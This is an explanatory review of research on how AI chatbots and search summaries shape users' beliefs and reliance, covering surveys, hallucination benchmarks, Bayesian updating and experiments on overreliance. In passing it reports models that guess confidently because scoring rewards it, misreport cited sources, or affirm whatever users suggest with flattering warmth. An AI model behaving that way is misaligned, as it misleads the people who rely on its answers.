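# How AI question-answering systems influence what their users believe and do

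## What are AI question-answering systems, and what does influence on their users mean?

An AI question-answering system is a chatbot or search feature that composes an answer to a question instead of only listing web pages. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are chatbots. The best-known search feature is AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. All of them run on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage of writing.

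*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 49% use chatbots, compared with 33% in August 2024. Pew changed the wording of the question in between, so the size of the rise is approximate. Among all adults, 24% use a chatbot daily, 42% use one to search for information, 20% to ask for medical advice and 13% to get news. Chatbot use is 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those aged 65 and over. More adults read AI search summaries than use chatbots. Six in ten say they read them, and another one in ten are not sure, which makes sense because the summaries appear on pages people open for the links.

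Those are people's own reports, whereas Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, measured what Google displayed. They took 12,000 queries from collections of real searches and ran them across 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025. In the United States, the share that brought up an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were the same in both years, the increase came from changes at Google, not from changes in what people typed. In 2025, about 58% of health queries worldwide got an AI answer, as did 60% of searches worded as questions, compared with 12% of searches for a particular website. The share for Covid queries rose from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues link that jump to the change of US administration, which is plausible, but two snapshots a year apart can't show exactly when it happened or establish its cause.

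### How a language model composes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the question and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. For a question q and an answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole answer is therefore

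P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

No term in that product measures whether the text is true. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that real text becomes more probable. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. Many current models also write intermediate reasoning before the answer, and an "effort" setting controls how much reasoning they write.

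Without web access, a model has to take every specific fact in its answer from its weights or from the question. Thousands of pages mention that ibuprofen can upset the stomach, so training leaves a strong trace of that fact in the weights. Perhaps only two pages give the share of patients who got a rash in some small trial, and the trace of that number may be too faint to recover. The model can still easily write a sentence giving a plausible number, because medical writing is full of sentences reporting that some percentage of patients developed a rash. If the number is wrong, the result is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. It reads as smoothly as a true statement because the model generates both in the same way.

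With web retrieval, the system turns the question into one or more search queries, fetches pages, selects passages and gives them to the model together with the question. The model then composes its answer from this longer input, usually with links. Retrieval helps a lot with recent or obscure facts, but the passages may be wrong or irrelevant, and the model may misreport good ones. Aral and colleagues describe an example of misreporting noticed by researchers at the University of Washington. Google told searchers that studies had found infection four times more likely in women who had an abortion, when the underlying study had found the higher risk in women who had opted *out* of one. Aral and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit of models with web access, in which roughly 30% of even a top system's individual claims had no support in the sources given. The audited models are now old, so the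 percentage is a poor guide to current ones, but this type of failure is still worth knowing about because a link to a real study makes it hard to spot.

### How often models guess

Scoring rules are another reason language models produce fluent falsehoods. Most tests of these models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will get models that guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the average gain from guessing becomes p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being right, so guessing raises the average score only when p is above one half.

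The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of the stricter kind. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures recall of facts in fields such as health, law, business and software, with a net score that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize refusals. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 open-answer questions for the test. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all.

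By that measure, the leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

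It is easy to read 59% as "more than half of its answers are false", and that is a mistake. The denominator leaves out everything the model got right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a little arithmetic on the firm's published scores shows what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
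| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

(Figures are rounded. The hallucination rate for Fable and the number right for Opus come from the arithmetic.)

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Argon does, but it also gives about six times as many wrong answers. Which is more useful to a person depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether the person would notice it. Fable is the better choice for a pub quiz, but there is a good case for Argon when the question is about a drug dose. A low rate of wrong answers doesn't prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates on the firm's list, at 8%.

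The trend is mostly good. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong, for a net score just above zero. Fable's net score is now 67, on a question set from which the firm has removed the easy questions. Progress on guessing has been less steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but then rose, on the current question set, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

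A model's hallucination rate depends on the questions and the denominator used in the test. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% by late afternoon the same day, as Fortune (2026) found by comparing archived copies. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. The OpenAI and Artificial Analysis figures don't contradict each other, because the tests differ, but neither shows how often an ordinary user gets a false answer to an ordinary question.

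### One answer in place of ten links

Someone who searches the web for a drug's side effects may see results from a hospital, the manufacturer, a patients' forum and a law firm looking for clients. Readers can tell something from the names and web addresses about who wrote each page and why. They have to choose among the sources, and often find that they disagree. An AI-composed answer blends such sources into one text with an even tone, and moves their names into links that people click less often than ordinary search results.

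Aral and colleagues found that the text of AI answers varied less than that of ordinary search results in every category of query they tested. To check whether this only reflected the uniform style of machine prose, they had a single model paraphrase a quarter of both kinds of result, and the difference remained. The AI answers also drew less on little-visited websites and more on sources that a media-rating database marks as low in credibility. References accompanied 92% of AI answers to non-Covid queries, but only half of those to Covid queries.

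The answer also fits the question, which is a large part of its appeal. Someone who takes two medicines can ask about taking them together and get a paragraph on that, without reading two leaflets and guessing how they combine. But an answer that fits the question can hide a mistake in it. Aral and colleagues mention a test in which Perplexity and the Arc search engine both confidently described an invented idea, "Jevin's theory of social echoes", and included references. An ordinary search for a theory that doesn't exist brings up pages that plainly don't match, which can alert the reader to the problem, but the composed answers removed that clue.

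### Four kinds of influence

Suppose a man started a blood-pressure tablet three weeks ago and now has a dry cough. He asks a chatbot whether the tablet could be the cause. (It could, because one common class of these drugs gives some patients a dry cough.) The chatbot answers that the tablet is the likely cause. He believes this and stops taking the tablet. Next he asks which blood-pressure drugs do not cause a cough. This question assumes that the first answer was right, so the second answer builds on it. Then he describes his experience on a patients' forum, where a retrieval system may pick it up as a source for someone else's answer. The process runs from question to answer to belief to action, then to later questions and eventually to the sources for later answers, and an error introduced at any step can carry over into the steps that follow.

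"Influence" can mean several things in this story. The simplest is a change in belief. He thought he had a cold, and now he thinks the tablet is causing his symptoms.

He might instead have suspected the tablet all along, in which case the answer only took him from fairly sure to certain. His view of the cause stayed the same, but his confidence rose. Researchers who ask people to rate a claim from 0 to 100 capture both kinds of change in one number, the belief update, which is the change in how strongly a person holds the claim after receiving an answer. The distinction still matters because his confidence determines whether he looks any further, and confidence can rise when accuracy does not. A good match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence, 80% are true.

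The system's answer can also change what he does. He may stop the tablet or phone the pharmacist. Reliance means adopting the answer or acting on it. It becomes overreliance when the answer is wrong and his own judgment or a check would have done better. Belief and action change separately more often than one might think. He may accept that the tablet causes the cough and go on taking it, or he may have been half sure for a week and phone only because of the advice in the answer.

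The slowest kind of influence is a change in how people look for information. For example, a user starts asking the chatbot first when he has a symptom, and after a year he no longer reads the leaflet that comes with his medicine. No single answer causes this change, and a half-hour experiment can't measure it.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. In the Pew survey, 58% of chatbot users said chatbots make them better informed, and 10% said chatbots make them less informed. These answers measure how informed people feel, which is closer to confidence than to correct belief.

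### Two older findings, and how to tell cause from coincidence

Before chatbots were widely used, psychologists had found that people trust machines both too much and too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system against other evidence, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Trained pilots made both errors in flight-simulator studies in the 1990s. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency: in forecasting experiments in the 2010s, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes went back to human judgment, even when the algorithm had made fewer mistakes than the human.

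The results probably conflict partly because the forecasters saw the algorithm's errors, while the pilots worked with equipment that was nearly always right. The man with the cough is closer to the pilots, since he may never learn whether the answer was correct. Aversion still exists, however. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% told Pew that distrust of their accuracy was a major reason. Chatbot users are therefore probably more trusting on the whole than non-users, which complicates any study that observes only users.

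A usage log can show what people did after an AI answer, but not what the same people would have done without one, because those who get AI answers differ from those who don't, and so do their questions. In a randomized experiment chance decides who gets the AI answer, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, and a difference in outcome beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the answer. The effect size is how large that difference is, either in plain units such as percentage points or as a fraction of the ordinary spread between people:

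d = (average with the AI answer − average without it) / standard deviation.

If people who read the answer put the chance that the tablet is to blame at 70 out of 100 on average, those who didn't read it say 60, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 10/20, or 0.5. A result is "statistically significant" if chance alone would seldom produce it, and in a big enough study even a half-point difference can be significant.

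## How far does one answer move a person's belief?

It helps to start with how far an answer should move a belief. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the ideal case. Suppose a woman gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, an AI affirms it, and she thinks the AI is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 claims like this one, 30 are true, and the AI affirms 27 of them. The other 70 are false, and the AI wrongly affirms 7. That makes 34 affirmed claims, 27 of them true, so her belief should rise to 27/34, or about 79%. Written out, the rule is

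P(true | affirmed) = P(affirmed | true) × P(true) / [P(affirmed | true) × P(true) + P(affirmed | false) × P(false)].

If she thinks the AI is right only 60% of the time, she should expect it to affirm 18 of the 30 true claims and 28 of the 70 false ones. Her belief should then rise to 18/46, or about 39%. If she thinks it does no better than a coin toss, her belief should stay at 30%.

So the same answer can justify a move of 49 points, 9 points or none, depending on how reliable she thinks the system is for this kind of claim. She has little evidence for judging that, since even published tests of a single model can give widely different results, as they did for GPT-6 Astra.

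The arithmetic is easier in odds. Her starting odds are 3 to 7. An AI that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to affirm a true claim as a false one, and multiplying her odds by this "likelihood ratio" gives 27 to 7, which is 79% again. A system that affirms whatever its user suggests is equally likely to affirm true and false claims, so its ratio is 1 and its agreement shouldn't change anyone's belief (a later section covers such systems).

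### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure influence by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a city has 400,000 inhabitants, a chatbot gives 600,000, and the person settles on 480,000. The person moved 80,000 of the 200,000 between the two figures, so the weight given to the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright.

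*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that people making forecasts gave advice an average weight of 0.38 when it came from an "enterprise" AI, 0.41 from a "personal" AI and 0.44 from a human expert. With 69 people per source, these differences are probably too small to rank the three. A weight near 0.4 doesn't by itself show that people listened too little. The best weight is 0.5 if the adviser's estimate is about as good as one's own and the errors in the two estimates are independent.

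The formula divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. *Strategic Advice* handled this in a common way, by dropping cases with a gap under five units, then setting ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. That is reasonable, but it discards the cases in which the AI agreed with the person, and it treats anyone who moved away from the advice as having ignored it. Even without those adjustments, the measure doesn't capture a rise in confidence. If someone guesses 600,000, gets the same answer from the AI, and goes from fairly sure to certain, their weight of advice is undefined.

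### Switching sides and shifting in strength

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, used two measures that do capture such changes. They filed their hypotheses and analysis plan before running an online experiment with 304 US adults. Participants rated a statement from 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100%, read an AI response and rated the statement again. Twelve of the statements were checkable factual claims, and twelve were opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Participants could not set the slider to 50%, so they had to take a side.

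A belief switch is a change of side. The belief shift is the distance moved towards the AI's position. With ratings recentred so that 50% becomes zero, x₁ the first rating, x₂ the second, and a equal to +1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it,

belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁),

and a switch occurs when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. If the AI supports a claim that someone rated at 30%, and that person goes to 45%, the shift is 15 points with no switch. Going to 55% is a shift of 25 points and a switch.

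On average, participants shifted 15.4 points on facts and 10.9 on opinions. The share of ratings on the AI's side rose from 63% to 80% for facts and from 50% to 65% for opinions. The AI was always right about the facts, though nobody told the participants this. They still got a fifth of the facts wrong after seeing the correct answer.

Wu and colleagues also sorted every response by the kind of change. Some participants misread which side the AI was on, so the table gives the shares for both the AI's actual position and the position the participant thought it took.

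| What the participant did | Actual position | Perceived position |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Already agreed and grew surer | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Still disagreed but less strongly | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Did not move | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% | 12.2% |

Counting only switches would miss the second and third rows, which together cover more than a third of all responses. Participants misread the AI's position in about one trial in ten, which accounts for a good part of the odd moves in the last row. Hedged answers produced more of these moves than other answers did.

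The experiment mainly tested the effect of wording. A low-detail response had one source and one key fact, while a high-detail response had at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). High detail roughly doubled the odds of a switch and added almost 4 points to the shift. The average shift was 10.6 points for hedged answers, 15.6 for neutral ones and 13.2 for emphatic ones. Only the neutral tone produced significantly more switches than hedging.

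Wu and colleagues take this to mean that overconfident language puts people off. They may be right, but they compared each tone with hedging and didn't compare the neutral tone with the emphatic one, so the evidence that hedging makes an answer less persuasive is stronger than the evidence that emphasis does. They also noticed that the language model hedged only when told to, so its ordinary tone was the one that moved people most.

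These estimates probably overstate how much one answer changes a person's belief. Wu and colleagues picked facts that were not common knowledge, and people shifted more when their first opinion was weak. About 94% of the participants reported at least moderate trust in AI. Participants also gave their second rating right after the answer, so nobody knows how much of the shift remained a week later.

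Asking people how much an answer influenced them is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. Participants rated the influence of emphatic and neutral answers about equally, at 62 and 63 out of 100. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated an AI's advice above a human's, but donations after either kind of advice did not differ from those of people who received none.

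### How people depart from Bayes' rule

To compare people with Bayes' rule, a researcher needs to know how reliable the advice is, even if the participants don't. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) met this condition in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, an experiment with photographs of faces. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the AI's advice.) Each of 377 people looked at 160 photos and estimated the chance that the person shown was over 21. They then saw a message from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. Accurate estimates raised their chance of a bonus. Participants' first judgments were right 62% of the time and their revised ones 66%, so they would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 76% of the time.

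An "Over 21" message was 2.75 times as likely for a person over 21 as for one under. Take participants who were nearly sure that a face was under 21, giving "over" a 2.5% chance on average. By Bayes' rule, the message should take someone at 2.5% to about 7%. They went to 32%. Now take someone at 45%, who should go to about 69%. Participants between 40% and 50% moved only about 8 points. So people overreacted where they had seemed certain and underreacted where they were unsure, which is close to the reverse of the ideal. (These Bayesian figures assume that the AI's errors have nothing to do with what the participant saw in the photo. If faces that fool people also fool the AI, its advice is worth less.)

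Economists often describe such departures with a bent version of Bayes' rule. In odds form, the version that Kovach and colleagues fitted is

new odds = e^α × (likelihood ratio)^β₁ × (old odds)^β₂.

This is Bayes' rule when both exponents are 1 and α is 0. An exponent below 1 means that people give too little weight to the advice (β₁) or to their own starting belief (β₂), and α is a general lean towards "over 21". The estimates were 0.51 for β₁ and 0.78 for β₂. A β₁ of 0.51 means that people treated a likelihood ratio of 2.75 as if it were about 1.7.

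The bent rule still fits badly, because any rule of this form predicts tiny moves by people who are almost certain. A simpler rule, called weighted inertial updating, predicted new data better with one adjustable number instead of three. Under this rule, people who already lean the AI's way keep their belief, and everyone else moves a fixed fraction of the way to 50%, estimated at 56%. Someone who starts at 30% and gets an "Over 21" message therefore moves to about 41%, while Bayes' rule would move them to 54%. People seem to have treated the message as a reason to doubt their own view rather than as evidence with a particular strength.

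Loose use of the slider probably explains some of the overreaction. Someone who reports 2% after four seconds' thought may not mean 2%. People drag a slider to the end when they mean "pretty sure", so a big move from there is less strange than it looks. But when Kovach and colleagues treated the extreme reports as milder beliefs, the modified Bayesian rule still fit the data less well than the alternative.

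### Why averages mislead

In 78.6% of the rounds in the photo experiment, the participant did not change the number. About one participant in twelve never changed it. The averages above therefore combine mostly zeros with a minority of changes that were often large.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, studied this mixture directly, for the belief that matters most in Bayes' rule: how reliable the AI is. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked through 30 trials each on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial a participant saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then gave the chance that the AI would be right in future. The researchers compared each change with a Bayesian benchmark that treats the starting opinion as if it were earlier experience:

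expected accuracy = (S × p₀ + successes) / (S + successes + failures),

where p₀ is the starting opinion and S is the number of past trials it is worth. With a starting opinion of 70% worth ten trials, one failure should lower the estimate to 7/11, or about 64%.

Overall, reported beliefs moved about half as much as the benchmark, with a slope of 0.49. But 67.3% of the changes were exactly zero, and among the reports that did move, the slope was 0.95. Biswas and colleagues call this split between moving and not moving the "belief update gate". It differs from the traditional reading, in which people are conservative and adjust a little each time. They are rightly careful about the 0.95, because picking out the reports that moved selects the larger changes. It therefore doesn't show that people are good Bayesians once they pay attention. Some people may also have left their reports unchanged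 because their beliefs moved too little to bother reporting. However, the people who never changed their reports had seen feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, and by the end their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by 30 points, against 21 for the others.

The same average change in belief can have different practical consequences, depending on how it is spread across people. Suppose 100 people each give a false claim a 30% chance of being true, and their average rises to 40% after an AI affirms it. Perhaps each person rose 10 points, in which case nobody yet thinks the claim is more likely true than false. Or perhaps 80 ignored the answer and 20 rose to 80%, in which case 20 people now believe something false and may act on it, for example in a medical or financial decision. The average belief and the average weight of advice are the same in both cases, so studies of AI influence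 should also report the share of people whose beliefs changed.

Wu and colleagues found inertia, meaning no movement, in only 22% of responses, compared with 79% in the photo experiment. The most likely reason is that their AI gave facts and sources, while the photo assistant gave only a verdict, 160 times, with a reminder that nobody had to change anything. Chatbot answers look much more like the answers in Wu's study, so the very high rates of inertia in the photo experiment probably don't carry over to chatbots.

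### Do people discount an AI that disagrees with them?

University of Michigan researchers reported in 2026 that people discount an AI that disagrees with them. A sensible person may do the same with an unfamiliar source, so this isn't necessarily bias.

Suppose a man is 95% sure that a claim is false, and an AI affirms it. If he knew that the AI was right 90% of the time, his belief in the claim should rise from 5% to 32%. But suppose he has never used this AI, and thinks it equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50%. The disagreement is then evidence that the AI is less accurate, because an accurate one would seldom affirm something he has strong grounds to reject. By Bayes' rule, his belief in the claim should rise only to 11%, and his belief that the AI is the accurate kind should fall from 50% to 22%. If the AI had agreed with him, that second belief should have risen to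 63%. IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an account of three experiments by a researcher at the French business school, similarly reports that people whose expectations had so far been met tended to dismiss a contradictory AI suggestion as a malfunction.

In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with a voice assistant, the AI's agreement raised people's confidence by 0.96 scale points, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. The paper argues that an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence from disagreement as they gain from agreement, so it treats this gap as the clearest sign of confirmation bias.

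That doesn't follow, because people can change their minds. Suppose someone is 70% sure of one of two diagnoses and consults an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the AI agrees, Bayes' rule raises the person's confidence to 90%. If it disagrees, the person should switch to the other diagnosis and be 63% sure of it. Confidence in whichever diagnosis the person favors therefore rises by 20 points after agreement and falls by 7 after disagreement, without any bias. *What's the Difference?* itself reports that some participants adopted the AI's view with about the confidence they had first had in their own, and that these participants moved far more after contradiction than after confirmation.

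Other experiments also count against a general discount. Wu and colleagues found that participants who thought the AI disagreed with them moved about 25 points further towards it than those who thought it agreed. Some of that difference arises because people who already agree have less of the scale left to move along, but people who shut out dissent would be unlikely to show this pattern. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people consulted panels of several AIs and became less confident when the panel was split. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared chatbots with different personas and found that users' odds of losing confidence were about five times higher with an "objective" persona than with the standard one, though the estimate is very imprecise.

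People may resist persuasion by an AI less than persuasion by another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while either posing as a person or presenting itself as an AI. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and it persuaded them more. This advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't reply to, so it may not apply to a search summary.

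A better test of people's judgment is whether they take into account what they know about the source. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the photo assistant was 76% accurate, which barely changed how they updated their beliefs. But the two groups had little reason to behave differently, because the uninformed group guessed 67% on average and the informed group later put the accuracy at 68%. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides stronger evidence that people fail to adjust. In that study, a chatbot recommended one of two index funds, one of which was plainly worse. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not reduce its influence on which fund people chose.

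Feedback seems to work better than a label. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers argued for assigned answers, true or false, and people who got feedback learned to adjust how much they trusted each adviser, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. So giving less weight to an unfamiliar AI's answers seems mostly sensible. The weakness is in how people use a warning without feedback, and people reading a chatbot's answer usually have no feedback.

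## When do people accept answers that are wrong?

Someone who gets no feedback has to decide whether to follow an answer without knowing whether it is right, and can go wrong in two ways:

| | User follows the answer | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

The rate at which people agree with an AI doesn't measure how often they accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions. Anna follows it on those 80 and rejects the 20 errors. Ben follows it on 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the AI 80% of the time, but Anna makes no mistakes, while Ben accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones.

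People sometimes agree with an AI that had no influence on them. Someone who already believed the wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore looks only at cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one counts as overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right counts as underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found ten that took the first answer into account and ten that did not, so two studies that report "overreliance" may mean different things by it.

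Asking people for a first answer makes an experiment less realistic, because people often ask a chatbot before they have an answer. A control group without the AI avoids this problem by showing how many mistakes people make anyway. Another difficulty is that a chatbot's reply may be partly right, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. For example, someone may accept the diagnosis in a reply but ignore the dose. The experiments below avoid this difficulty by using questions with short answers.

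### Puzzles with a secretly faulty AI

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

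Participants solved seven such puzzles. Those with AI access could consult ChatGPT (running the older GPT-4o model) inside the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification each time.

In the first experiment, people without the AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Correct answers raised accuracy by about 25 points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 14. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

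The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because the faulty AI gave the answer that people tend to reach on their own. More than half of the answers from people without AI were also wrong. The 15-point drop is a better measure of the harm, though the average includes people who never opened the chat.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a faulty AI followed it 73% of the time, overrode it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the whole 73% as surrender, but they did not measure how closely people scrutinized the AI's output.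 Because the wrong answers to these puzzles are tempting, some of the people who followed the AI may have read its justification carefully and found it convincing.

Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, even though half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more of the wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the others.

### Time, money and temperament

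The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the deadline cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the same deadline, people who used the chat at least twice were accurate 71% of the time when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong. The deadline didn't clearly make people more likely to follow wrong answers. They followed 72% of them under time pressure and 75% without it. An analysis of all three experiments found more surrender under time pressure, but the estimate is very imprecise.

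In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overrode 42% of the faulty answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the correct ones, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Since the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show whether one or both of these helped.

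Even with payment and feedback, people did worse with a faulty AI than they did alone. When the AI was wrong, they got 46% of the puzzles right, compared with 31% in the control group. Working alone, they got 64% right, compared with 42%. The faulty AI therefore lowered their score by about 19 points and the control group's by about 12.

Trust in AI was the strongest personal predictor of accepting wrong answers. Among people who consulted a faulty AI, each extra standard deviation of trust roughly quadrupled the odds of following it rather than overriding it and getting the puzzle right. Each extra standard deviation of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or enjoyment of effortful thinking cut those odds by more than half. The results varied between experiments, and in the second, fluid intelligence made no detectable difference to how often people followed the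 AI. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just spent ten minutes following the AI.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to answer. In ordinary life people can also admit that they don't know, which is often the best response to a hard question. Philosophers and psychologists call this suspension of judgment.

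*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on whether AI advice affects that willingness. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. One question was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered that it was a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

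In the first experiment (Study 1a), people without AI answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The live AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers (Study 1b). In that version, the shares were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

Study 2 also measured people's confidence. Without AI, average confidence was 30 out of 100 and 28% of responses were correct. With AI, average confidence was 76 and only 10% of responses were correct. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

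Participants in these conditions lost nothing by answering wrongly, so they had little reason to decline. To change that, Marcoccia and colleagues paid other participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for "I don't know". In Study 2, which explained the payments once at the start, they had no significant effect on how often people declined. Study 3 reminded participants of the payments with every question. Study 4 kept the reminders but showed the AI's answer automatically, much as a search engine shows an unrequested summary.

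| | Study 3 (advice on request): "I don't know" | Study 3: correct | Study 4 (advice shown automatically): "I don't know" | Study 4: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 35% | 27% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 39% | 27% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 7% | 14% |

When money was at stake, people in Study 3 asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3, and more of their answers were right. The AI's answers were the same in both conditions, so people must have overridden or avoided more of them. But the AI still had a much larger effect than the money. Based on the Study 3 figures, a participant without AI would lose about 3 cents on average over the six questions, and a participant with AI would lose about 36 cents.

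Studies 3 and 4 had nearly the same results, which suggests that people defer to an answer whether or not they chose to ask for it. The effect could therefore apply to AI Overviews as well as to chatbots, although a real search page also shows links to other sources.

These experiments don't show how often people go wrong with AI in practice, because the researchers chose both the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong. They also tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered most of the questions correctly, though all three got the question about Monica's car wrong. If participants had used one of these models, many of the "I don't know" responses they gave up would have been replaced by right answers. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses by as much.

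### Warm and neutral chatbots

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, does not establish what makes people follow a wrong answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of human-like AI, notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues are a cause.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested one such cue, a warm tone. Each of 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. One of the wrong answers was that Asian elephants were the first non-primate animals to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. (The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins.) About half the participants got a neutral chatbot, and the rest got one that gave the same information with emojis and began each answer with "Amazing question!".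 Everyone could search the web or ask another AI.

The odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm. Yazan and colleagues emphasize this effect, but warmth raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much (0.66 in log-odds, against 0.72 for wrong answers). The increase for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Most likely, warmth makes people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right.

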